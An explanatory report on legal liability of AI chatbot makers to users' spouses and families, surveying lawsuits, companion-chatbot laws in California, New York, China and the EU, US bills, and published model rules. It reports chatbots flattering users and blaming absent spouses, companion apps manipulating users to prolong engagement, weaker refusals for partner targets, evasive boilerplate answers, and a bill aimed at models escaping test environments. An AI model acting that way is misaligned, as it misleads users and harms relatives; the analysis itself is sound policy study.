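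OpenAI first argued that the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It has since asked the court to reject them on the merits. Its motion denies that it has a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn" when a patient threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI filed the motion some weeks before the unredacted text became public on 7 December, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家.

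OpenAI says in its motion that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI offers these figures as evidence that ChatGPT behaved well. The families could reply that so many refusals should have made the company worry about this user.

OpenAI can cite such figures only because it has the conversations. It had tried to keep the excerpts in the complaints sealed, but on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Corley allowed only narrow redactions. She found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that limits the disclosure of electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT. A therapist's notes would have had much stronger protection.

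The anonymous Californian woman whose former boyfriend allegedly stalked her told OpenAI she was in danger, so the company didn't have to work out who was at risk. Her complaint says the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and then did nothing to his account, according to Bloomberg Government. The police later arrested him, and he faces charges of assault with a deadly weapon and making bomb threats. A duty to act on a credible report from a named person would be far easier to follow than a duty to find dangerous users among millions.

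### A narrow duty to warn, and false alarms

In *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, the law professor Anat Lior (2026) would start with the clearest cases by imposing a duty only after a company's system has flagged a user and a human has reviewed the conversation. She thinks confidentiality is less of an obstacle than it was in *Tarasoff* because American law only weakly protects chats with software. Her approach would also let courts consider what a company knew and did without first deciding whether a chatbot is a product.

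She would consider extending it to users who threaten only themselves. Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, killed himself in October 2025 after forming what his father, in a lawsuit, calls a romantic attachment to Gemini. His father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks and that Google never restricted it. Lior suggests that users might name an emergency contact. Many married people would name their spouse, which could be disastrous if they are afraid of that spouse.

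Other proposals focus less on warnings. Florida's attorney general wants companies whose chatbots take part in crimes to face fines, pay victims and accept outside monitors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. Nonnecke (2026), in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, wants a federal duty to take reasonable steps to protect children who use chatbots from foreseeable harm. That duty would not extend to the relatives of adult users.

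Lior worries most about accuracy. Even clinicians are poor at predicting violence, and the rarer an event is, the larger the share of false alarms. Suppose a chatbot has 800 million users, of whom 1,000 are planning to kill someone. Its software catches 900 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest, or about 800,000 innocent people. If human reviewers then cleared 99% of those and missed none of the 900, the company would still report nearly nine innocent users to the police for every dangerous one. A police visit is a serious matter for someone who was writing a crime novel, or who typed in anger that he could kill his wife.

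Users who knew this might stop confiding in chatbots, including those who most needed to be talked out of something. The duty could also lead companies to review fewer conversations. OpenAI's critics know about the banned account because OpenAI was monitoring its users, and under a rule that depends on human review, a company that never did so would be safer from liability. Lior expects courts to reject such wilful blindness, but they would then have to decide how much surveillance a careful company must carry out, which her narrow rule was meant to avoid.

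The proposal would matter to a spouse in only a few cases. Gates was an identifiable person living with the user, so he fits *Tarasoff* better than most mass shooting victims. But he would have to show that OpenAI had flagged his wife's conversations before he fell ill in July 2025, and that someone there had read them.

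## California's SB 243 and other companion-chatbot laws: whom they protect

Most of the law that James Gates and Karen Pruitt would rely on comes from judges' decisions in cases about doctors, carmakers and lovers. Legislatures have begun to write rules specifically for companion chatbots. These rules mostly protect users, and mostly from suicide, from mistaking software for a human or, for children, from sexual content. Some may still allow claims by a spouse, child or parent who never used the app.

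### What California requires of a companion chatbot

California enacted SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers AI systems that give humanlike answers and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. National Law Review notes that the law excludes commercial and technical bots. Tess, Dale Pruitt's invented girlfriend, clearly fits the definition. A general assistant such as ChatGPT is a closer case. Its maker could argue that people buy it for work, but the definition depends on what a system can do, and Chris Smith proposed marriage to a ChatGPT persona.

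Under SB 243, an operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and the operator must publish the protocol's details, according to a digest by Plural, a legislation tracker. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must tell users it is not human. The operator must also warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. From July 2027, it must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

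Minors get additional protections. The law firm ZwillGen explains that operators must remind them to take a break after every three hours of continuous use. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging minors to engage in sexual conduct.

None of these duties concerns a user's marriage. An operator can comply with all of them and still sell a chatbot that plays a devoted girlfriend and tells married men to skip counselling.

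### Whether a spouse is "a person who suffers injury"

The California Legislature's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* is more generous in its section on lawsuits, which lets "a person who suffers injury in fact" because of a violation sue for an injunction, attorney's fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The fees matter because few lawyers would otherwise take a case worth a few thousand dollars.

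Karen's best argument is that SB 243 lets a "person" sue, while its duties refer repeatedly to the "user". Legislators could have written "user" in both places if they had wanted only users to sue, and judges usually assume that such a change in wording is deliberate. The plaintiff must have suffered "injury in fact", a term from the law on who may bring a case. It means a harm that is concrete, personal to the plaintiff, and real or imminent. California's unfair competition law also requires the plaintiff to have lost money or property, but SB 243 does not.

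The company could reply that federal courts, which developed the phrase, define it as harm to a "legally protected interest", and that California stopped protecting a spouse's interest in affection in 1939. That is a decent argument if a wife has lost only her husband's love, but it doesn't work if she has also lost money.

But Karen's bigger problem is that her injury must result from a violation. In the version of her case where Dale stays healthy and leaves her, he is an adult who knows Tess is software and never mentions suicide. The midnight notifications, the remarks about Karen and the message about the counsellor break no rule in SB 243, so she would lose even if a court read "person" broadly enough to include her.

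Karen would have a stronger claim if the facts were slightly different. Suppose Tess had insisted that she was a real woman, the app had shown no notice that she wasn't, and Dale had still spent $41,000 of the couple's savings on her. It would be enough that the missing notice misled Dale, whereas in her consumer claim Karen would have to explain how the company deceived *her*. Or suppose Dale had told Tess that he wanted to die, the company had no suicide protocol, and he killed himself. Karen would then be a person injured by a violation under almost any reading of the law, though she would still have to show that a working protocol would probably have made a difference. A mother whose 14-year-old used an app with no break reminders could likewise claim what she had paid for his treatment, if she could link his illness to the missing reminders.

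The minimum award is hard to predict because the statute sets it at $1,000 per violation but doesn't explain how to count violations. Dale's minimum would be $1,000 if a court treated the missing notice as one violation, but $3.2 million if it counted each of the app's 3,200 messages. A judge would probably choose an amount much closer to $1,000.

A violation could also support an ordinary negligence claim. California courts can presume that someone who broke a safety statute was careless, but only if the plaintiff belongs to the group the statute was meant to protect and suffered the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. A wife suing over her divorce meets neither condition, so the word "person" would not help her invoke the presumption.

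The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 300 and the California Assembly's analysis of SB 1119, both later bills, describe the existing right to sue using the word "person" rather than "user".

### New York dropped the words about other people

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, has similar duties but no such opening. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires an operator to have a protocol for detecting when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer that user to a crisis service. New York Legislature's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* also requires a notice that the user is not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours after that. Adults must get these reminders too, whereas California doesn't require its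 break reminders for adults.

Only New York's attorney general can enforce the state's AI companion law. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* reports that private people cannot sue under it and that the maximum penalty is $15,000 a day. A widow in Buffalo whose husband's app ignored his talk of suicide could report the company to the attorney general, but she would need another claim, such as negligence, to seek damages.

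An earlier New York bill, Assembly Bill 6767 from March 2025, went further by also covering "possible physical harm to others" and "possible financial harm to others" that a user expressed, according to BillTrack50. Neither phrase survived into the law's duties. The physical-harm provision fits Gates's situation quite well, since his wife allegedly asked ChatGPT about poison. The financial one might have applied to a husband who told his companion he was about to empty the joint account. However, the bill required notifications only to users, so a wife planning a poisoning might have received a crisis line's number without her husband being warned.

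### China restricts virtual partners for minors

China has gone furthest in regulating emotional attachment itself. Five government agencies issued its Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services in April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. They aim partly to curb users' dependence, according to MLex's *China sets rules for companionship AI, balances oversight with innovation* (2026).

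The Measures apply to services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" through text, images, audio or video, according to Xinhua (2026), the state news agency. When the draft appeared, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) considered it a crucial open question whether the rules would cover only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final rules exclude customer service, work assistants, education and tools that answer factual questions, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains. A husband who confides in a virtual girlfriend is therefore using a regulated service, but one who asks a work assistant what is wrong with his wife may not be. Press accounts of damaged marriages describe many conversations of the second kind.

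Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or virtual family members. They must also verify ages and provide a special mode for minors with time limits and parental controls. Parents, who are not users themselves, can therefore restrict the relationship while it is going on, a power neither American state gives them. Spouses get no equivalent control over each other's apps, and it would be alarming if they did, because controlling spouses would have it too.

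The Measures aim in part to protect the rights and interests of "individuals", according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). That word is broad enough to include a user's spouse, but a statement of purpose is a weak basis for a claim, and the Measures rely on supervision by regulators. Supervision can work faster than lawsuits. Xinhua reported that by the time the rules took effect, the major platforms Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao had announced that they were suspending their AI agent features. The timing suggests that the rules were the reason.

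### The European Union: the claimant need not be the user

The most useful law for a spouse may be the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which was not written specifically for companion chatbots. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It replaces a 1985 directive, whose rules will still cover chatbots already on sale by then, though a substantial modification may make one count as a new product.

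The reformed EU Product Liability Directive avoids much of the American argument over whether a chatbot is a product. It covers stand-alone software, software used online as a service, and AI systems (Pliauskaite, 2024, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*). Liability is strict, so a claimant has to prove only a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, "any natural person" who suffers damage from a defective product is entitled to compensation. This right is not limited to the buyer or the user. The damage must be of a listed kind, such as death, personal injury, or damage to property or data. Personal injury now includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A recital, or explanatory paragraph, at the start of the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) narrows this to damage that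 is medically certified, affects the victim's general state of health and could require therapy or treatment.

Suppose the Pruitts live in Dublin and Dale downloads a version of the app released in 2027. He never falls ill, but Karen finds the chats, stops sleeping, and a psychiatrist treats her for severe depression. In California, her claim for lost companionship would depend on an injury to Dale, but under the directive her own diagnosed depression could count as the injury. The directive also does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party contributed to the harm, so Dale's part in it would not automatically reduce what the company owes.

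She would still face serious obstacles. The list doesn't include the loss of Dale's affection, her legal fees or a second rent. Someone who sleeps badly and cries for a month after a separation has probably not suffered a medically recognised injury. Divorce often makes people depressed whatever caused it, so the company would argue that Dale's departure made her ill and that its app did not make him leave. National courts may also disagree about whether the law covers someone who became ill because the product changed another person's behaviour.

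The company's other defence, similar to one Judge Conway has heard, would be that the chatbot's advice is information rather than a product. The directive treats software, but not information, as a product, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice drew a similar distinction under the old rules. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader injured her foot. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A company would compare its chatbot's marriage advice with the horseradish column. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a newspaper column is not written for one reader or based on what he said last week, but Karen would again do better to rely on the notifications and the saved note.

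The European Commission withdrew an accompanying proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove claims that depend on fault. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this has left and the case for trying again.

### Federal proposals in the United States

Congress has several drafts that mention harm to outsiders, and none is law.

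The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Karen's worst problem is that she can't show that anyone meant Tess to turn Dale against her. The Act might solve that problem, but telling a man that his wife is cold may not count as an action *against* the wife. The sponsors seem to have had other actions in mind, since Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) refers to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

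The proposal also concerns frontier models, the most capable ones. It probably wouldn't cover a small companion company that trained its own model, but it might cover a large developer that rented a frontier model to such a company. That would reverse the usual position, in which the deployer that wrote the character is the easier target. The three sponsors, one of them a Republican, released the text as a discussion draft on 2 December 2026. Even if Congress passed it, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

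Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, released her own discussion draft in October, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The draft addresses harm by AI agents, systems that act on their own, for instance by sending emails or moving money. It would fit a chatbot that emailed a woman's employer false accusations about her much better than one that merely agreed with her husband.

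The AI LEAD Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products. Private plaintiffs could then sue over defective design and failure to warn, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*. In his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley said that parents "and any consumer" could sue when AI harms them or their children. That covers a non-user like Megan Garcia, but a user's wife would still need an injury that product law recognises, as she does under common law.

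Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft from March 2026 comes closest to giving spouses a claim. Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* lists financial harm, reputational injury and "psychological anguish" among the harms for which developers would be liable, alongside physical injury. Anguish is much easier to show than the certified illness the EU requires, and almost any abandoned spouse could show it. The reputational provision might help the Californian woman whose former boyfriend allegedly used ChatGPT to write false reports about her. A deployer that substantially modified a model would face the same liability as its developer. If courts read the draft to include anguish that reaches a spouse through the user, it could bring back something like alienation of affection in every state, without requiring malice.

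The Senate has shown little sign of debating AI bills soon. In September 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found three other AI bills in the Senate and no timetable for a vote on any of them.

As of early December 2026, a spouse who never used the product would stand roughly as follows.

| Law | Protected person | Main duty | Remedy | Use to a spouse |
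|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Users, especially minors; any injured "person" may sue | Suicide protocol, notice that the chatbot is not human, safeguards for minors | Injunction; actual damages or $1,000 per violation; legal fees | Good after a suicide or a costly deception that a violation caused; none for lost affection |
| New York, AI companion law | Users | Suicide protocol, repeated notices | Attorney general may seek up to $15,000 a day | No claim of her own |
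| China, Interim Measures | Users, especially minors and the elderly | Curb dependence; no virtual partners or relatives for minors | Supervision by regulators | Indirect; parents get controls |
| EU, Product Liability Directive | Any natural person | Sell products that are not defective | Compensation without proof of fault | Possible if she has a medically recognised illness |
| US, SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Third parties, among others | Safety standards for frontier models | Developer liability for unintended actions | Doubtful, and not law |
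| US, Blackburn draft | People whom AI systems harm | Avoid defective or careless design | Damages, including for psychological anguish | Potentially large, but not law |

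## What companion products could owe a user's family

No companion-chatbot law in force governs what a chatbot may write about its user's wife. Some developers have published their own rules, and a judge or legislator looking for a standard of care might well start there. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its models, compares Claude to a contractor who builds what the client wants but obeys the safety codes that protect other people. If a husband complains to Claude about his wife, it should act on his behalf while giving some weight to her interests.

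Building safety codes work because people agree that houses shouldn't burn down, but people often disagree about whether a marriage should last. A code for chatbots could be as narrow as a ban on helping a user poison her husband or as broad as a duty to help couples stay together.

### Refusing to help a user hurt a relative

Hardly anyone would object if a chatbot refused to help a user poison, stalk or threaten a relative. The relative cannot see the conversation and often lives with the user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, requires a model to refuse once a user indicates an illicit purpose, even if it would have given the same information in another context. This is a root rule, so neither users nor companies building apps on the model can switch it off.

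A developer could test its model by repeating a harmful request and changing only the target, from a stranger to a colleague to a wife. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) reports from a comparison of this kind that models refuse less readily when the target is an intimate partner than a stranger. The paper likens this to the old habit of treating violence at home as a private matter. If the finding holds for the chatbots people use now, a wife gets less protection from her husband than a stranger would get from him, although he has far more opportunity to hurt her.

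Victims and abusers ask similar questions. A woman who asks how someone could track a phone may want to follow her husband, or may suspect that he is following her. OpenAI tells its models not to decide whether to refuse by asking users about their intent, so a model has to judge from the rest of the conversation. It can often avoid the problem by giving only the help a victim needs, such as instructions for finding a hidden tracker, which are of little use to someone who wants to plant one.

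### Not inventing facts about a relative

If a chatbot tells a woman that her husband is having an affair, he cannot respond to the accusation because he doesn't know about it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a mild version of this problem, in which Claude helped people read romantic intent into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to.

To avoid this, a chatbot has to keep what the user reported separate from any conclusions drawn from it. For example, it should treat a husband coming home at two in the morning as a report and his being unfaithful as a conclusion. The distinction matters most in an app's saved notes. If a note reads "User's husband is hiding money" instead of "User thinks her husband is hiding money", the app will treat her suspicion as fact in every later conversation.

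OpenAI has a root-level rule that a model should acknowledge a user's feelings without confirming unfounded beliefs that might cause distress. Its example is a user who thinks television newscasters can read his thoughts. A user who thinks her husband is spying on her is a harder case, because some husbands do spy on their wives. A tester could write a hundred accounts of a husband's behavior that fit both an innocent and a guilty explanation, then count how often the chatbot states the guilty one as fact.

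Users would lose very little under this duty, because a chatbot could still be candid with them. If a woman says her husband has a second phone and unexplained hotel bills, the chatbot can tell her that it looks like an affair, as a sensible friend would, as long as it presents the affair as an inference from what she has described.

### Not turning users against their families to keep them talking

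A man who spends the evening with his wife isn't using his companion app, so the company has a financial interest in the state of his marriage. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?*, a chatbot's friendliness drives engagement and revenue, as it does on social media. Friendliness is harmless enough by itself, but a company might also find that users stay longer when the chatbot criticizes their families.

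OpenAI has a root rule called "Respect real-world ties", which a companion company using its models cannot switch off. The models may not engage a user in a relationship that undermines his capacity or desire for relationships with people, and they may not flirt unprompted. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user confesses romantic feelings, and the model breaks the rule by claiming a special connection and telling the user not to worry about the others. Tess, the AI girlfriend that the fictional Dale Pruitt chose from a menu, would also break the rule by writing that she hates sharing him.

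However, the rule protects Dale's relationships in general, not his marriage to Karen. If he left her but kept seeing his friends and began dating, he would still have the capacity and desire for human company. OpenAI's rules against flattery and gratuitous abuse of individuals are also weaker, because a user can override them by asking explicitly, so Dale could request jokes at Karen's expense. That seems right, since people often complain about their spouses to friends. It is worse when the app brings her up unprompted, and Askell and colleagues similarly hold Claude to a higher standard for what it does without being asked.

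OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) notes that the Spec's rules describe the model, not the entire product, which also has features such as memory. A company could train a model that never criticised a user's wife and still send him a notification every midnight. A duty to users' families would therefore have to cover notifications, saved notes and how the company measures success, as well as the model.

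OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company's goal is not to hold people's attention, and that less time in the product is often a sign it worked. But the company also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and a man who confides in ChatGPT every night instead of talking to his wife would score well on that measure.

Testers could simulate married users for several weeks, count how often the app criticizes the spouse unprompted, and end some conversations with "my wife just got home" to see whether the app tries to keep them talking. The company could also check whether conversations with more criticism last longer. If they do, training the model to prolong conversations will tend to produce more criticism of spouses, even if nobody at the company wants it.

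The hardest objection is that a ban on jealous characters would interfere with fiction adults choose, for the sake of marriages that are mostly in no danger. Adults read novels about adultery, and some want to play out a story with a jealous lover. A narrower rule could let the character be jealous inside the story but forbid the app from invoking the user's real wife, whose name it has saved, to persuade him not to log off. Even this distinction is less clear when the user chooses a story about his own marriage.

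### Saying when it has heard only one side

A chatbot can take sides without inventing any facts. Anthropic found that in relationship conversations, Claude commonly agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, although it had only the user's account.

A disclaimer in the first reply would not solve this, because some users will argue. Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Across all personal guidance, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. A man who is told there may be another side to the story can reply that the chatbot has never met his wife and list more grievances, and the chatbot may well end up agreeing with him.

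Anthropic therefore built training scenarios from the ways people push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. It then tested newer models on real conversations in which older ones had already flattered the user. This test was hard because the earlier replies were presented as the new model's own, which made it harder to change course. The newer models did better, although Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training.

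A simpler test needs no access to the model. A husband and wife describe the same quarrel to the chatbot in separate conversations. If it tells each that the other is to blame, it is probably just agreeing with whoever is typing.

The chatbot could meet this duty by mentioning the missing side when that could change its answer, and by saying what it would need to know. This would be better than a fixed warning in every reply, which users would soon stop reading. Training a model to give such a warning might also teach it to care more about covering itself than about the user. Askell and colleagues have this worry about models trained to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't help the person.

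### Three replies to a worried wife

Suppose a woman writes that her husband is hiding money from her. He has been moving it out of their joint account, he gets irritable when she asks, and she wonders whether to leave him.

A flattering chatbot might reply, "This is financial abuse, and deep down you already know the answer. You deserve better." This reply states an accusation as fact and makes the wife's decision for her. Her husband might be stealing from her, but he might also be paying off a debt he is ashamed of.

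An evasive chatbot might reply, "Every marriage is different. You may wish to speak to a qualified counsellor." The company is unlikely to be sued for that. But if the husband really is emptying the account, his wife has learned nothing that would help her stop him. Askell and colleagues consider deliberately vague answers dishonest when they are given to avoid controversy, and they deny that unhelpful answers are automatically safe.

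A careful reply would be longer: "I can't tell from this whether he is hiding money, or why, but it's worth taking seriously either way. You could download the past year's statements and ask a family lawyer what belongs to you. Doing that wouldn't commit you to leaving. Does anything make you afraid to ask him about it?"

The husband might not like this reply either, since it sends his wife to a lawyer. But he has no right to keep her ignorant of their finances, and if he is innocent, the statements may clear him. The reply leaves the decision about the marriage to her and gives her a way to get the facts she needs.

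OpenAI gives an example of a good answer to a similar question, from a user who is no longer sure she likes a man and asks whether to break up with him. The chatbot tells her that only she can decide, and asks when things started to change. That suits a question about feelings, but it wouldn't be enough for the woman with the joint account, because the money could disappear while she reflects. She also needs information, which OpenAI's rule on legal and financial topics allows a model to give as long as it doesn't pose as her lawyer.

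### Why a duty to save marriages would be dangerous

The duties described so far would only stop a chatbot from making a marriage worse. A spouse might reasonably also want the chatbot to encourage the user to talk things over at home and to suggest ways to repair the relationship. Jiang and colleagues built a chatbot that helped couples feel closer. A company could test such a feature by asking both partners some months later how their relationship was going.

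Now change one fact in the example. The woman adds that when she last asked about the account, her husband hit her.

Most of the careful reply is now wrong. She could get hurt if she asks him again, or if she downloads the statements and he checks her laptop. The chatbot should ask whether she is safe now, tell her how to reach a domestic violence service, and warn her that he may be able to read the conversation. Although it has still heard only her side, it should not remind her of that, because the reminder would sound like disbelief, and she may have faced a lot of that already.

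A chatbot with a duty to support the marriage would have a reason to suggest a calm talk or a weekend away instead. Her situation is not rare. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) cites a World Health Organization estimate that roughly a quarter of women who have been in a relationship have suffered violence from a partner. If a chatbot's female users resemble women in general, that would be about 250,000 of every million who have been in a relationship.

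The company could write an exception for violence, but it would miss many victims. *Same violence, different answer* deals with coercive control, a sustained pattern of surveillance, isolation and rule-setting that wears down a person's freedom. It describes a woman whose partner wants to see her location at all times. She has come to blame herself for resisting, and asks a chatbot to help her put that into writing. She reports no violence, so a chatbot required to support the relationship would help her write a warm apology, and that would count as a success.

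Chatbots are not good enough at this to be trusted with the exception anyway. The same paper cites an expert review in which four models, two of them built for victims of partner violence, answered questions about abuse through phones and online accounts. Sixty percent of the answers lacked critical safety warnings.

Believing every report of violence can also do harm. James Gates says that his wife came to believe he was abusive while ChatGPT amplified her fears. But a chatbot can act on a risk without declaring anyone guilty. If a frightened woman is mistaken about her husband, giving her a shelter's number does him little harm, but telling her he is an abuser could do him a great deal. So the duty not to invent facts still protects him while she gets help.

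Testing for this requires people as well as software. In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), three people, two with experience in victim advocacy, rated 250 chatbot replies about abuse through technology. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, their agreement was 0.70 on whether a reply gave proper information about support, but only 0.36 on how far it respected the user's voice and choices. A regulator could fairly easily check that a chatbot mentions a helpline, but would struggle to check that it hadn't pushed a woman into leaving before she was ready.

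Battered husbands need the same help as battered wives. *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (2026) has a model judge whether posts from a relationship forum describe partner violence, given the genders of the writer and the alleged abuser. A developer could swap only the genders and see whether the model's answer changes.

A duty to support a user's relationships in general is much safer than a duty to support the marriage. OpenAI's rule refers to the user's "connection to the wider world", which for a woman with a violent husband may mean her sister, a colleague or a shelter. The rules for teenagers that OpenAI added in December 2025 also promote offline relationships and "trusted resources". The word "trusted" matters because some teenagers are in danger from a parent.

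### Published rules and measured behaviour

A company's published rules describe how it wants its models to behave, but the models may behave differently. OpenAI calls its rules a target, usually up to three months ahead of what its models do, and admits that training can accidentally teach a model to break them.

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured the gap for OpenAI. They wrote 596 test prompts covering 225 parts of the rules and had another model grade the replies. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. We can learn very little about marriages from these results. There were fewer than three prompts for each part of the rules, and every prompt was a short, everyday conversation with no attempt to trick the model, whereas Dale's trouble with Tess built up over fourteen months. Guo and Wolfe also warn readers not to take the absolute scores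 too seriously.

Another OpenAI figure, on emotional dependency, is more relevant. The Decoder reports that the company's models went from following its rules on dependency 50% of the time to 97%, and that ChatGPT now makes clear it is no substitute for human relationships. That is good news for a wife whose husband is growing attached to ChatGPT, but a model could discourage dependency every time and still tell him that she is selfish.

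Anthropic's evidence has the advantage of coming from real conversations, but it covers only what people typed. The company acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

Outside researchers have produced the best measurements of companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI. De Freitas and colleagues, for example, counted the manipulative replies that apps gave when users said goodbye. Character.AI's disclaimers that its characters are fictional don't help a user's wife, because she never sees them.

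Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should report how closely their models follow their published rules and how they ensure this. For families, the most useful figures would be how often a chatbot criticises an absent relative unprompted, and how often it blames that relative after hearing one side. Both are easy to measure, and publishing them every few months would make it hard for a company to let them get worse.

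### Lonely users, private chats and free speech

Some users have no marriage to protect. A widower whose children live abroad may find that talking to a warm, welcoming chatbot every evening is the best part of his day, and repeated suggestions to call a friend may only remind him that he has none. Anthropic found that some people had turned to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional.

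He loses nothing under the narrower duties, because a companion can be affectionate without insulting his daughter. OpenAI's ban on unprompted closeness is more debatable. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user mentions feeling a little lonely, and the model breaks the rule by saying it wishes it could hold the user. Many people would find that creepy from a general assistant, but a man who has paid for a companion might want it. Because the ban covers only unprompted closeness, it leaves some room for affection if he asks for it.

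Users' autonomy is the strongest argument against any duty to keep couples together. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, which surely includes whether to stay married. OpenAI forbids its models to steer users towards an agenda, including by leaving out relevant facts. A chatbot that withheld a lawyer's number to try to save a marriage would be steering the user in this way. The exception is an app that both partners join to improve their relationship, because they have chosen that agenda themselves. Even that app should stop pursuing it if one partner describes abuse.

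Privacy limits how a company may carry out these duties. The company should not tell a wife what her husband types or let her check, because a controlling spouse would be especially likely to use such a feature. It also should not read more of his conversations merely to find out how he talks about her. Companies can run all the tests described here on invented users or on conversations that people have agreed to share. The wife also has a privacy interest, because his chats may include her medical history and describe her worst moments. An app could keep the fact that he is married and discard other details about her.

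Free expression matters much more if a legislature imposes such rules than if companies adopt them voluntarily. A law against helping with a poisoning raises few problems. A law against stating false accusations as fact would resemble defamation law, which courts already accept within limits. But a law that forbade chatbots to criticise a user's spouse would single out one opinion, the one a mistreated wife may most need to hear. A law that required chatbots to say they had heard only one side would force them to say it to her too.

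The duties to refuse help with violence and not to invent facts survive all of these objections. So does the duty not to use a relative to prolong a conversation, at least for notifications and unprompted remarks. Training a chatbot to admit that it has heard only one side is a good aim, but a law requiring this would be a bad one. The duty to preserve marriages should be dropped.

Companies and their critics will probably argue longest about characters like Tess. Dale might still prefer her to his wife even if the company stopped her from mentioning Karen, let him log off undisturbed and sent him nothing at midnight.
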